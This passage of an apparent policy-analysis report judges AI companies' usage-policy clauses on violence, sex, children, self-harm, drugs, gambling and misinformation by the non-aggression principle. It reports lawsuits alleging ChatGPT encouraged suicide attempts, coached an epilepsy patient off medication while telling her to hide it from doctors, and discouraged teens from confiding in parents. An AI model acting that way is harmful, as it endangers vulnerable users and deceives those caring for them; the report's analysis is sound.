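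*Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) covers a report in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, says hateful comments on Facebook have quadrupled since 2025. The timing suggests that Meta's looser rules contributed, but a comparison over time can't rule out other causes.

### Gore and emotional harm

Meta's internal standards also covered violent pictures. If a user asked for "kids fighting", the chatbot could show a boy punching a girl in the face, but not one girl impaling another. For "man disemboweling a woman", it could show a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw but not cutting her, Global News reported. It could show someone kicking an elderly man as long as the image showed no death or gore.

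These limits depend on how shocking an image is, which has no bearing on whether it is aggression. A fictional victim has no rights to violate. If a user puts his former wife's face on the victim and sends her the picture, it may well be a threat, but a picture without blood could threaten her just as effectively.

Read literally, Anthropic's ban on glorifying or trivialising graphic violence could cover a horror comedy that plays a severed arm for laughs. Google's exception for artistic work would probably protect the film, but Anthropic lists no such exception alongside the ban.

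Anthropic also bans products that use "deceptive techniques with the intent of causing emotional harm". An example would be an app that sends people false news of a parent's death. Such an app is cruel but takes no property, so the clause is a drop. If the app demanded money for the funeral, the fraud clauses would cover it.

### Cruelty toward models

Only Anthropic bans cruelty toward models, and the ban is unusual because it protects no human being. Someone who spends an evening calling Claude worthless hasn't attacked a person or damaged Anthropic's property, since the model's weights don't change.

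The principle would support the ban only if the model had rights. Rothbard based human rights on the capacity to reason and choose, and in *The Ethics of Liberty* he denied rights to animals, endorsing a quip that they will have rights when they petition for them. He did allow that Martians might have rights if they were conscious, rational and able to communicate and cooperate with humans. Petitioning is a poor test, since a chatbot can already write a petition. It is much harder to establish whether a model is conscious, and libertarians have no agreed way to decide. The clause is a drop because the principle, as its defenders usually apply it, protects only people. That verdict would change if a model turned out to meet the conditions Rothbard set for Martians.

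### Verdicts

| Company | Conduct the clause bans | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Discriminatory practices or behaviour | Drop |
| Anthropic | Shaming, humiliating, intimidating, bullying or harassing individuals | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Anthropic | Coordinated harassment or intimidation | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Anthropic | Products that use deception to cause emotional harm | Drop |
| Anthropic | Abuse of or cruelty toward its models | Drop |
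| Google | Hatred or hate speech | Drop |
| Meta | Discrimination in employment, credit, housing and essential services | Drop |

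## Sexual content

Usage policies often put very different requests for sexual content under one heading, and sometimes in a single clause. For example, a chatbot user might ask for an erotic story about two invented adults or for a fake nude of a colleague. Only the second request involves a real person who might object.

### Fiction for adults

Explicit fiction about adults, written for adults, is the plainest drop in the four policies, because the characters don't exist.

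Google bans explicit content and gives pornography as an example, so a leaflet about contraception should be allowed. Its exception for artistic work might also protect a literary novel. Anthropic's four clauses cover sex acts, fetishes, incest or bestiality, and erotic chats. The first covers requests as well as depictions, so a user breaks it by asking for a sex scene even if Claude declines to write one. Like the other three, the clause on incest and bestiality would be dropped under the non-aggression principle, because it mostly concerns stories and separate clauses protect children.

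The best argument that pornography involves aggression comes from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who argued that pornographers force some women to take part. A film of a coerced performer records a crime, but a generated story has no performers. MacKinnon also argued that pornography subordinates women as a group, whoever appears in it. A libertarian would answer this as they would Waldron's similar case against hate speech, by saying that nobody owns other people's attitudes.

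OpenAI's contract with users has no clause against adult erotica, and Meta's Llama 4 policy names only solicitation and unlawful material. But OpenAI's rules for its models are stricter. Under its *Model Spec* (2025), a model should not write erotica except in artistic, scientific, historical or similar contexts. If a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the model should write the story but leave out the explicit details.

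The user who made that request has not broken the usage policy. He may break it if he then tricks the model into writing the explicit version, because OpenAI bans "circumventing our safeguards". A rule that isn't in the policy can therefore still bind users indirectly.

OpenAI had meant to relax the rule. Fortune (2025) reported that the company loosened its guidelines on sexual and violent material in February 2025, calling this a move away from "AI paternalism". In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and said the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI delayed the feature twice and then shelved it in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The feature had no launch date in September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*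 (2026) reported that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica.

Altman's slogan is close to Mill's and Rothbard's refusal to protect competent adults from themselves. Most of the objections that defeated the plan were not about force. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot, and some investors saw little profit in the feature, The Next Web reported. Engineers also found that models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. OpenAI's age-estimation system was wrong about 10% of the time, so it could have let children use the feature.

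### Children

A child cannot consent to sex, because children don't understand what they would be agreeing to and adults can easily pressure them. An adult who has sex with a child therefore commits aggression even if the child said yes. Grooming, or winning a child's trust in order to abuse them, directly helps commit the same crime.

Libertarians still have to decide when childhood ends. In *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard treated parents as trustees for their children and held that a child gains full self-ownership by leaving home. This is a bad test for sexual consent, because a ten-year-old who runs away knows no more about sex than she did before and is much easier to exploit.

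Feinberg's approach in *Harm to Self* (1986) works better. He thought that consent counts only if it is voluntary enough, and that immaturity or ignorance can make it less voluntary. But children mature gradually, so lawmakers have to pick an age, which is 16 in England and 18 in California. Anthropic uses 18 everywhere. Any fixed age will be wrong for some teenagers, and the non-aggression principle doesn't determine which age to use.

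The principle also applies less directly to someone who copies an old abuse image without paying, since he took no part in the abuse. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court gave two reasons for letting states ban distribution: the trade encourages further abuse, and circulating a permanent record of the abuse adds to the child's suffering. The first reason fits the non-aggression principle well, because anyone who buys new material is paying for a crime. The second fits less well, because it is about harm rather than aggression. The bans on child sexual abuse material are keeps because they mainly concern the abuse of real children and the trade that feeds it.

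Some sexual images show a real child whom nobody touched. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* describes how users flooded the social network X with "undressing" images made by Grok, a rival chatbot, including some of minors. Abusers can use such fakes to frighten a child into sending real pictures. Libertarians who expect adults to protect their pictures by contract cannot expect this of children, who are unable to make contracts, though a strict Rothbardian might still say that a doctored picture takes nothing from the child. This report therefore classes the ban on sexual images of real children as a keep, whether or not software made the images.

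### Invented children

The principle is harder to apply when the child doesn't exist. Anthropic bans sexualising minors even in fiction. The only sexual content OpenAI prohibits its models from producing under any circumstances is content involving minors, real or fictional, although the models may discuss abuse in educational, non-graphic terms.

The argument for dropping such a ban is that there is no identifiable victim. Disgust isn't a ground for force under the principle, however justified it is. Rothbard would also reject the argument that someone who looks at invented material may later abuse a real child, as he rejected the argument that drinkers may later commit crimes.

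One argument on the other side is that a generated picture of nobody in particular may still depend on crimes against real children, if the model learned from images of abuse. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 suspected items of abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The argument is a strong objection to training on that material, but it doesn't apply to a written story or to a model whose developers removed the abuse images first.

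Another argument concerns grooming. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* warns that people can misuse AI to create synthetic abuse material, alter existing images and groom children on a larger scale. An abuser who shows a child an invented picture to make abuse seem normal is using it as a tool of aggression. But bans on grooming already cover him, and the argument doesn't apply to somebody who never shows the picture to anyone.

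Realistic fakes could also waste the time of police trying to find real children. Rothbard would probably call this too remote to justify force. Nozick might disagree, and people who lose access to such pictures have a very weak claim to the compensation he required.

Anthropic's clause on sexualising minors is disputed, because it explicitly includes fiction and other clauses cover the abuse of real children. OpenAI's clause on "sexualizing children" doesn't mention fiction, so it is classed as a keep on the assumption that it mainly concerns real children.

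American law also separates real children from invented ones. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography, partly because making it involves no child victim. Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene images of minors, including drawings, whether or not the child exists. In *United States v. Anderegg* (2025), a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home but let charges of producing and distributing them continue. The government appealed the dismissal. England and Wales are stricter because a 2009 law makes it a crime to possess even some drawings.

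### What children may see

OpenAI also bans exposing minors to sexual or violent content, along with "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". Meta bans the illegal distribution of obscene and other material to minors. Consent matters only for conduct that would be aggression without it, so a child's inability to consent doesn't settle whether these acts are aggression. Arithmetic lessons, for example, aren't aggression even though children don't consent to them.

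These three clauses are disputed. A shopkeeper who sells a gory comic to a 15-year-old uses no force, but many libertarians would call it abuse if an adult deliberately showed pornography to a small child, even without touching the child or planning to. Others would leave all such decisions to parents. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added separate principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17, so here too the company restricts its models as well as its users.

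### A leaked photograph and a generated one

Non-consensual intimate imagery means real or generated sexual images of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. For example, a woman sends her boyfriend a nude photograph, and he posts it online without her consent after they separate.

Rothbard recognised no property right in a person's image or reputation. In *The Ethics of Liberty*, he also denied any right to privacy beyond the right to keep intruders away from one's body and belongings. A hacker who stole the photograph from the woman's phone would have trespassed on her property, but the boyfriend did not, because she sent it to him.

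Her best claim under Rothbard's theory is contractual. Rothbard wouldn't enforce a bare promise to keep the picture private, but she could have sent it on condition that nobody else saw it. Few couples spell this out, so a court would have to infer the condition from the circumstances. That inference is easy, since hardly anybody sends such a picture expecting strangers to see it.

The claim weakens as the picture spreads. Kinsella would say the condition binds only the boyfriend, because a stranger who finds the photograph on a forum never agreed to it. But Rothbard's mousetrap example suggests that the stranger can't acquire a right to copy the picture, because the boyfriend never had that right himself.

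Fraud covers fewer cases. The boyfriend obtained the photograph by deceit if he was already planning to post it when he asked for it, but not if he meant to keep his word and turned vindictive a year later.

In *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (2014), the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks base the woman's claim on consent. They argue that consent given within a trusted relationship does not extend outside it, just as a customer who hands a waiter a card to pay for dinner hasn't agreed to let the waiter pass on the number. A strict Rothbardian would reply that misusing the number takes the customer's money, while posting a picture takes nothing the woman owns.

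Suppose a man downloads a colleague's holiday photograph from her public profile, has an app generate a nude version and posts it. She never sent him anything, so she could not have attached a condition. He deceives viewers if he passes the picture off as real rather than labelling it a fake, but even then he doesn't take their property. On Rothbard's view she has no claim against him.

A libertarian who wants to give her a right to her likeness could argue that people own their likenesses because they own their bodies, at least for sexual purposes. Kinsella's argument against copyright applies here too, because such a right would let her control the pixels on a stranger's computer. The right would also be hard to apply to identical twins, because one twin might agree to a picture that shows the other's face equally well.

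Even so, Rothbard's view has an unattractive result. The first woman may have a claim in contract, though she could have avoided the leak by never taking the photograph, while the colleague has no claim, though she could have avoided the fake only by keeping every picture of her face off the internet. Feinberg's idea of harm covers both women, since each man wrongfully sets back a serious interest.

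The US Take It Down Act (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-generated. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

Google's and Anthropic's clauses on this imagery are disputed. OpenAI's clause on "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content" is mixed because sexual violence is plainly force. Meta's Llama 4 policy doesn't name such imagery, but its bans on harassment and on disclosing sensitive information could cover the leaked photograph and perhaps the fake.

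### Threats to share

Anthropic's clause also covers threats to share intimate images, which raises the libertarian dispute over blackmail. For decades, Block has defended Rothbard's view that blackmail should be legal. In *Defending the Undefendable* (1976), he compared the blackmailer favourably with the gossip, because the blackmailer gives the victim a chance to buy silence before revealing the secret.

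Block wrote *The Second Paradox of Blackmail* (2000) with Kinsella and the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe. The first paradox is that it is legal to reveal a secret and legal to ask for money, but a crime to ask for money in exchange for keeping the secret. The second is that the law generally doesn't treat the deal as blackmail if the person whose secret it is makes the first offer. The three think both paradoxes disappear if blackmail is legal.

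The legal scholar James Lindgren offered a different solution in *Unraveling the Paradox of Blackmail* (1984), arguing that a blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to someone else. A man who threatens to tell a wife about her husband's affair uses her interest in the truth to make money for himself, and if the husband pays, she never finds out. Block could reply that the wife doesn't own the information either.

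Block's argument assumes that the blackmailer has a right to publish. A hacker who stole a woman's photograph has no such right, and neither does a boyfriend who accepted one on condition that he keep it private. If either demands $500 not to publish, he is threatening to violate her rights, which makes the demand extortion.

Under Rothbard's theory, however, the man with the generated picture may publish it, so he may apparently also charge the colleague $500 not to. Nozick's more sensible view is that a blackmailer may charge only for what he gives up by keeping quiet, which is nothing if he made the fake in order to sell his silence.

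Rothbard's position looks even worse if the man demands sex instead of money. He hasn't threatened force, so it seems Rothbard would have to count the colleague's agreement as consent. Nearly everyone would disagree, and a libertarian who sides with them needs a broader idea of coercion than the non-aggression principle contains.

Sextortion of children is still an easy case. Sextortion means using sexual images to extort money, sex or further images, and a child can't consent to that bargain. OpenAI and Anthropic both ban it in their child safety clauses, and both bans are keeps.

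### Prostitution and trafficking

A sex worker in New Zealand, where prostitution is legal, might have a chatbot write her an advertisement. She and her clients agree on a service and a price, and nobody threatens or cheats anyone. Rothbard argued in *For a New Liberty* that prostitution is the sale of a labour service and that governments have no right to forbid it. The first chapter of Block's *Defending the Undefendable* is about the prostitute.

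Trafficking usually involves force or fraud. A recruiter might falsely promise a woman a job as a waitress abroad, take her passport when she arrives and threaten to beat her unless she sells sex.

He might also show her a contract in which she agreed to work for him for three years. Rothbard would not enforce it, because he thought people cannot give up control of their own will. If the man lent her $5,000 for the journey, she may owe him the money, but he can't make her stay.

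The legal definition of trafficking covers more than force and fraud. Under the United Nations' trafficking protocol of 2000, a recruiter can be a trafficker if he exploits an adult by abusing a "position of vulnerability", which could include desperate poverty. A strict libertarian would object that poverty alone doesn't make an agreement involuntary. The protocol doesn't require force, deceit or abuse of vulnerability when the victim is a child, which fits the view that a child can't agree to be exploited.

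Opponents of legal prostitution argue that it increases trafficking. *Does Legalized Prostitution Increase Human Trafficking?* (Cho, Dreher and Neumayer, 2013) compared up to 150 countries and found larger reported inflows of trafficked people where prostitution was legal. But traffickers hide what they do, and some countries look harder for victims than others, so reported numbers are weak evidence of how much trafficking occurs.

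*Decriminalizing Indoor Prostitution* (Cunningham and Shah, 2018) uses a better natural experiment. A court decision in effect decriminalised indoor prostitution in Rhode Island from 2003 to 2009, and reported rapes fell by about 30%. This evidence concerns violence against women in one small state and doesn't settle the question about trafficking. A libertarian would in any case say a willing sex worker should not lose her freedom because of a trafficker's crimes.

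Anthropic bans trafficking and prostitution in a single clause, so that clause counts as mixed. Meta covers them separately, so its clause on trafficking, exploitation and sexual violence counts as a keep and its clause on "sexual solicitation" as a drop. Meta lists solicitation as an example of unlawful activity, so the New Zealand advertisement may not break the rule, since prostitution is legal there.

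### Verdicts

| Company | Conduct the clause bans | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| OpenAI | Sexual abuse, grooming, sexualisation and exploitation of children (four clauses) | Keep |
| OpenAI | Exposing minors to age-inappropriate content | Ambiguous (disputed) |
| OpenAI | Underaged sexual or violent roleplay | Ambiguous (disputed) |
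| Anthropic | Human trafficking or prostitution | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Anthropic | Abuse material, exploitation, grooming, child abuse and paedophilic relationships (five clauses) | Keep |
| Anthropic | Sexualising minors, including in fiction | Ambiguous (disputed) |
| Anthropic | Non-consensual intimate imagery, including threats to share it | Ambiguous (disputed) |
| Anthropic | Sexually explicit content (four clauses) | Drop |
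| Google | Child sexual abuse or exploitation | Keep |
| Google | Non-consensual intimate imagery | Ambiguous (disputed) |
| Google | Sexually explicit content | Drop |
| Meta | Exploitation of or harm to children | Keep |
| Meta | Human trafficking, exploitation and sexual violence | Keep |
| Meta | Illegal distribution of material to minors | Ambiguous (disputed) |
| Meta | Sexual solicitation | Drop |

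## Self-harm, drugs, gambling and unlicensed advice

A man who loses a week's wages at a casino hasn't attacked or cheated anyone, and most people wouldn't find his gambling offensive, so a ban on helping him gamble needs some other reason. Many clauses on suicide, eating disorders, drugs, gambling and professional advice are paternalistic, meaning they protect adults from the results of their own choices. Others only require users to obey the law.

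### Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders

All four companies ban help with self-harm. Google's clause reads simply "Facilitates self-harm". OpenAI has one clause for suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and it bans promoting them as well as facilitating them. Anthropic also bans glamorising suicide and self-harm, and asking how to hide them from others. Meta puts "self-harm or harm to others" in a single clause, although only harm to others can be aggression. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* notes that Meta's technical report for Llama 2 had earlier listed self-harm and eating disorders alongside defamation and discrimination.

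Anthropic has separate clauses on eating disorders and on "harmful idealization" of body weight or shape. The second covers content that ranks or critiques people's bodies by size. Read literally, it would stop a bodybuilding judge from drafting his notes with Claude. It also bans body shaming, which makes it partly a rule about offence.

The argument for dropping these clauses starts from self-ownership. A person who owns her body may decide what happens to it, even if she decides badly. Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that people may do anything to themselves, or let others do it, unless they owe a third party a duty not to. On this view, a terminally ill woman who chooses to die violates nobody's rights, even if her family suffers terribly, because they don't own her. A friend who helps her at her request doesn't violate anyone's rights either.

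A user who breaks one of these clauses is usually the person at risk. People cannot commit aggression against themselves, so the non-aggression principle gives no reason to forbid adults from asking about their own lives.

Some users might instead want help urging another person to commit suicide. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a woman who, at 17, had pressed her suicidal boyfriend over the phone to kill himself. Rothbard, who didn't hold people responsible for inciting a riot, might have excused her too. But a person in despair may be less free than a rioter to ignore such urging. Kinsella and Tinsley would presumably hold her responsible if she intended his death.

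### A choice made in a crisis

The self-ownership argument depends on the person having really made a choice. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), Feinberg imagined a patient who asks for a drug that his doctor considers harmful. If the patient wrongly believes the drug is safe, he hasn't chosen to be harmed, and stopping him doesn't override his choice. If he knows the danger and thinks the pleasure is worth it, Feinberg would let him have the drug. If he wants the drug because it will harm him, Feinberg thought the wish was strange enough for others to step in and find out whether he was ill or confused. They would have to let him go ahead if the choice turned out to be voluntary.

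Feinberg later called this position soft paternalism. It allows interference only when a choice isn't voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism allows interference even with a clear-headed decision. *Harm to Self* also requires a choice to be more voluntary when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse, so a decision to die has to meet the highest standard.

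Many suicidal people probably don't meet it, because the wish to die often passes. *Fatal and Non-fatal Repetition of Self-harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House, 2002) reviewed studies of patients treated after harming themselves and found that about 7% had died by suicide more than nine years later. This suggests that most people who survive such a crisis go on living, though it doesn't directly measure how often people change their minds, because not all of these patients had meant to die.

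A lawsuit filed in July 2026 raises this kind of doubt about consent. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, reports that he accuses the chatbot of encouraging manic thinking. If the allegations are true, it's hard to see the attempt as a considered decision to dispose of his own property.

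Some libertarians reject even soft paternalism. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz argued in *Fatal Freedom* (1999) that people may try to talk someone out of suicide but may not lock him up to prevent it. Rothbard also opposed committing people to mental hospitals against their will. One danger they saw is that a test of voluntariness can become impossible to pass. If psychiatrists treat the wish to die as proof of illness, nobody with that wish will count as competent.

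That is a good reason to distrust some tests, but a test doesn't have to rely on the wish itself. Mania and delirium have other symptoms, and a decision made an hour ago is suspect simply because it was hasty. A libertarian can also defend a brief rescue as a guess that the person would consent. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious stranger makes the same guess, and hardly anyone calls the surgeon an aggressor. If the rescuer is wrong, a competent person loses some time, which is less serious than the risk of letting a confused person die. Szasz could fairly answer that psychiatrists have sometimes extended detentions of a few hours to years.

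Szasz objects to force, however, and a company that declines a request uses none. OpenAI says ChatGPT shows people at risk local crisis resources and encourages them to contact a professional or someone they trust, which Szasz could also accept.

The suicide and self-harm clauses of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google count as drops because they mainly concern what people do to themselves. So do Anthropic's clauses on eating disorders and body ideals. The companies still have an excellent reason to keep the suicide clauses, because they can rarely tell a settled decision to die from a crisis. A reader who thinks most requests for help with suicide come from people unable to consent could class those clauses as disputed, since helping someone to a death she hasn't really chosen may be aggression. Meta's clause is mixed because it also covers harm to others.

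### Drugs and gambling

Anthropic bans illegally producing, acquiring, selling or distributing controlled substances. An earlier version of its policy also listed their "use", but the current drug clause doesn't. A festival-goer who asks whether a pill is safe with his heart condition therefore doesn't break that clause, though he could still break the general ban on illegal activity. Meta's clause covers "regulated/controlled substances" as well as illegal drugs, so it could apply to a pharmacist asking about an ordinary prescription. OpenAI's usage policy doesn't mention drugs.

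Under the non-aggression principle, an adult who buys cannabis from a willing seller wrongs nobody. Defenders of drug laws answer that addicts steal to pay for their habit. Rothbard replied in *For a New Liberty* that prohibition makes drugs expensive, so legalizing them would reduce theft. Whether or not he was right about prices, the theft is a separate act, and the law can punish it directly.

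Addiction is a better objection, because a person who freely chose the first dose may have little choice about the hundredth. A soft paternalist could use this to justify waiting periods or warnings, but it doesn't support a ban on the first dose. The principle does condemn a dealer who secretly puts a stronger drug in his pills, since he takes the buyer's money by deceit and may poison the buyer. Neither Anthropic's nor Meta's drug clause singles out such sales, so both are drops.

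Only OpenAI bans "real money gambling". The ban applies regardless of local law, even in Las Vegas, where casinos are legal. It is unclear whether it covers asking ChatGPT to work out the odds for a small bet on a horse. OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, which govern merchants who sell through its shopping features, separately exclude online casinos and cannabis products.

Under the non-aggression principle, the gambling clause should be dropped, because each player agrees to risk his stake and knows he may lose it. Rothbard found laws against gambling absurd, partly because a thorough ban would make criminals of two friends who bet on a football match. Rigging a roulette wheel is fraud, because the players agreed to a fair game, but the fraud clauses already cover it.

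### Advice without a licence

Meta bans the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", including law, medicine and finance. OpenAI's clause is narrower than it used to be. According to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the October 2025 version restricted the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a professional was suitably involved. The law firm thought the revisions were essentially meant to limit liability. The current clause applies to people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others, so someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash doesn't break it.

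Anthropic requires a qualified person to review high-risk recommendations. This rule covers unlicensed advice but not general information, such as an explanation of how a treatment works. Google has a clause on misleading claims of expertise but none on unlicensed advice.

Libertarians have long opposed compulsory licences. Milton Friedman, an American economist, argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that medical licensing lets doctors restrict their own numbers and raises the price of care. He preferred certification, under which anybody may practise but only those who pass an exam may use the title. A patient could then knowingly choose a cheaper, uncertified adviser. Without a chatbot, somebody who can't afford a doctor may get no advice. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit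 After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

*OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, IBTimes, 2026) reports on the case of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned how she would come off her medication, without a doctor's approval, and advised her to hide the plan from her doctors. They claim that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

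Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that Wan had worried that the medication affected her speech and might hurt her chances of finding a new job. The New York Times, which reviewed her messages, found that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used an older model and that newer ones are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. The family has not proved its allegations in court.

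If the claims are true, Wan resembles Feinberg's patient who wrongly believes the drug is safe. She wanted a job, and nothing suggests that she knowingly accepted a serious risk of death to get one. A soft paternalist could justify stopping her, but a strict libertarian would point out that nobody forced her to follow the advice or took anything from her.

OpenAI's current advice clause would not have covered her, because it restricts people who build tools for others. ChatGPT's answers to its own users depend on the Model Spec instead. According to IBTimes UK, the family's lawyers point out that users can't override the Model Spec's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, while its guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority.

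A policy based on the non-aggression principle would drop both advice clauses. OpenAI's clause also forbids claiming that an AI holds professional credentials. Such a claim would be fraud if patients paid for a qualified doctor and got a chatbot, but the clause is mainly about advice, and a separate clause covers fraud.

The lawsuits that eight states filed against OpenAI in October 2026, under their consumer protection laws, come closer to a complaint that Rothbard would recognise. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Iowa's claims that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to commit suicide. The states also accuse the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, according to *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026). No court has yet upheld their claims. Under Rothbard's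 theory of fraud, a customer who paid for a product because its maker falsely described it as safe could demand the money back. But someone who used the free version paid nothing, so the theory gives him little to recover, however badly the chatbot hurt him.

### Teenagers

The self-ownership argument is about competent adults, so it gives no reason to let a 13-year-old take the same risks. Besides its clauses on sexual and violent content, OpenAI has three others for minors, which ban promoting unhealthy dieting or exercise to them, shaming their bodies, and promoting or facilitating "dangerous challenges or age restricted goods and services".

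The non-aggression principle supports these clauses only in part, because not every bad influence on a child is force. An adult who talks a ten-year-old into a dangerous stunt comes close to using force, since he causes an injury through the child's own body and the child can't consent to the risk. The same argument could apply to talking a girl into a diet that makes her seriously ill. Selling a lottery ticket to a 17-year-old is much harder to call aggression, and libertarians who treat parents as trustees might also let a parent buy the ticket for him. The clauses on dieting and challenges are therefore disputed, while the clause on body shaming is dropped because shaming is an insult rather than force, whatever the child's age.

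Levy reports that OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent or guardian's permission, which fits the idea of trusteeship. But that permission means little if parents don't know what their children discuss with the chatbot. Arizona's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that Habib's parents allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that OpenAI never warned them.

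OpenAI has also used its rules as a legal defence. The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued the company in August 2025. OpenAI replied that its terms prohibited asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*). It also said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The family disputes OpenAI's account and accuses it of releasing the model despite concerns about flattery and safety (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*).

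The defence based on the terms looks weak from a libertarian point of view, because a contract binds only people who are able to agree to it, and a suicidal 16-year-old is among the users least able to do so.

### "Any other criminal activity"

Each policy also has a clause that covers crime in general. Meta bans "any other criminal activity", and Anthropic bans violating "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". Google bans facilitating illegal activities and lists access to illegal or regulated substances as an example. OpenAI bans "illicit activities, goods, or services", and "illicit" can mean improper as well as illegal.

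These four clauses are mixed because they treat burglary and cannabis alike. A user who asks how to get into a neighbour's house while she is away is planning aggression, and no other clause in Google's or Meta's policies plainly covers the request. So someone applying the principle can't simply drop the clauses, but the principle doesn't support banning most of what they prohibit, such as working without a permit.

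What the policies prohibit also depends on where the user lives. California lets an adult grow up to six cannabis plants at home, while Idaho makes growing even one a crime. A gardener who moves from Los Angeles to Boise could break Anthropic's policy by asking for help growing plants that were legal under California law. Federal law bans the plants in both states, and Anthropic's clause doesn't specify which law applies when state and federal law conflict.

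On a libertarian view, some laws are themselves aggression. Thailand can imprison people for up to 15 years for insulting the king. Read literally, Anthropic's clause forbids a Thai student from using Claude to draft a rude essay about the king, although the essay threatens nobody and only the police would use force. Companies have practical reasons for such clauses, since they have to operate under the same governments and can't list every crime, but the clauses also forbid peaceful acts wherever the law does.

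### Verdicts

| Company | Conduct the clause bans | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Drop |
| OpenAI | Illicit activities, goods or services | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| OpenAI | Real-money gambling | Drop |
| OpenAI | Tools that give tailored advice without a licensed professional | Drop |
| OpenAI | Promoting unhealthy dieting or exercise to minors | Ambiguous (disputed) |
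| OpenAI | Shaming minors' bodies | Drop |
| OpenAI | Dangerous challenges or age-restricted goods for minors | Ambiguous (disputed) |
| Anthropic | Illegal production, acquisition or sale of controlled substances | Drop |
| Anthropic | Violating any other applicable law | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Anthropic | Promoting, facilitating or glamorising suicide or self-harm | Drop |
| Anthropic | Promoting or facilitating eating disorders | Drop |
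| Anthropic | Harmful idealisation of body weight or shape | Drop |
| Google | Facilitating self-harm | Drop |
| Google | Facilitating illegal activities | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Meta | Any other criminal activity | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Meta | Unlicensed practice of a profession | Drop |
| Meta | Illegal drugs and controlled substances | Drop |
| Meta | Self-harm or harm to others | Ambiguous (mixed) |

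## False statements, elections and undisclosed AI

A lie is aggression under the non-aggression principle only if the liar uses it to take something from someone or injure them. Much of what people call misinformation, such as a man telling his neighbours that NASA faked the moon landing, does neither.

American constitutional law makes a similar distinction. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The defendant had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. Under the leading opinion, governments may still punish lies told to get money or other valuable things, such as a job.

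### Four lies

A salesman sells an apricot extract as a cure for cancer, though he knows it isn't one. This is fraud, because his customers paid for a cure and didn't get one. All four companies ban fraud, and those bans would remain under the principle.

Now suppose he posts the same claim online but sells nothing, and a woman who reads it gives up chemotherapy and dies. She has lost far more than $60, but he has taken nothing from her, and Rothbard would not call him an aggressor. If he knows the supposed cure is a poison, such as bleach, then he is an aggressor by Kinsella and Tinsley's reasoning about the letter bomb, because he has poisoned the people he tricked into drinking it.

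A false polling date is harder to classify. If someone texts people in one neighbourhood that Tuesday's election is on Wednesday, anyone who believes the message loses the chance to vote. A company director who sent shareholders the wrong date for their annual meeting would cheat them of a right that came with shares they had bought. A libertarian who accepts a minimal state might say that citizens hold their votes in much the same way. Rothbard, who regarded the state as a criminal gang, would deny that anyone can own a share in it.

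In 2016 Douglass Mackey spread a similar lie in the United States by posting images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him of conspiring against voters' rights, but a federal appeals court reversed the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy. The court didn't decide whether such a lie can be a crime.

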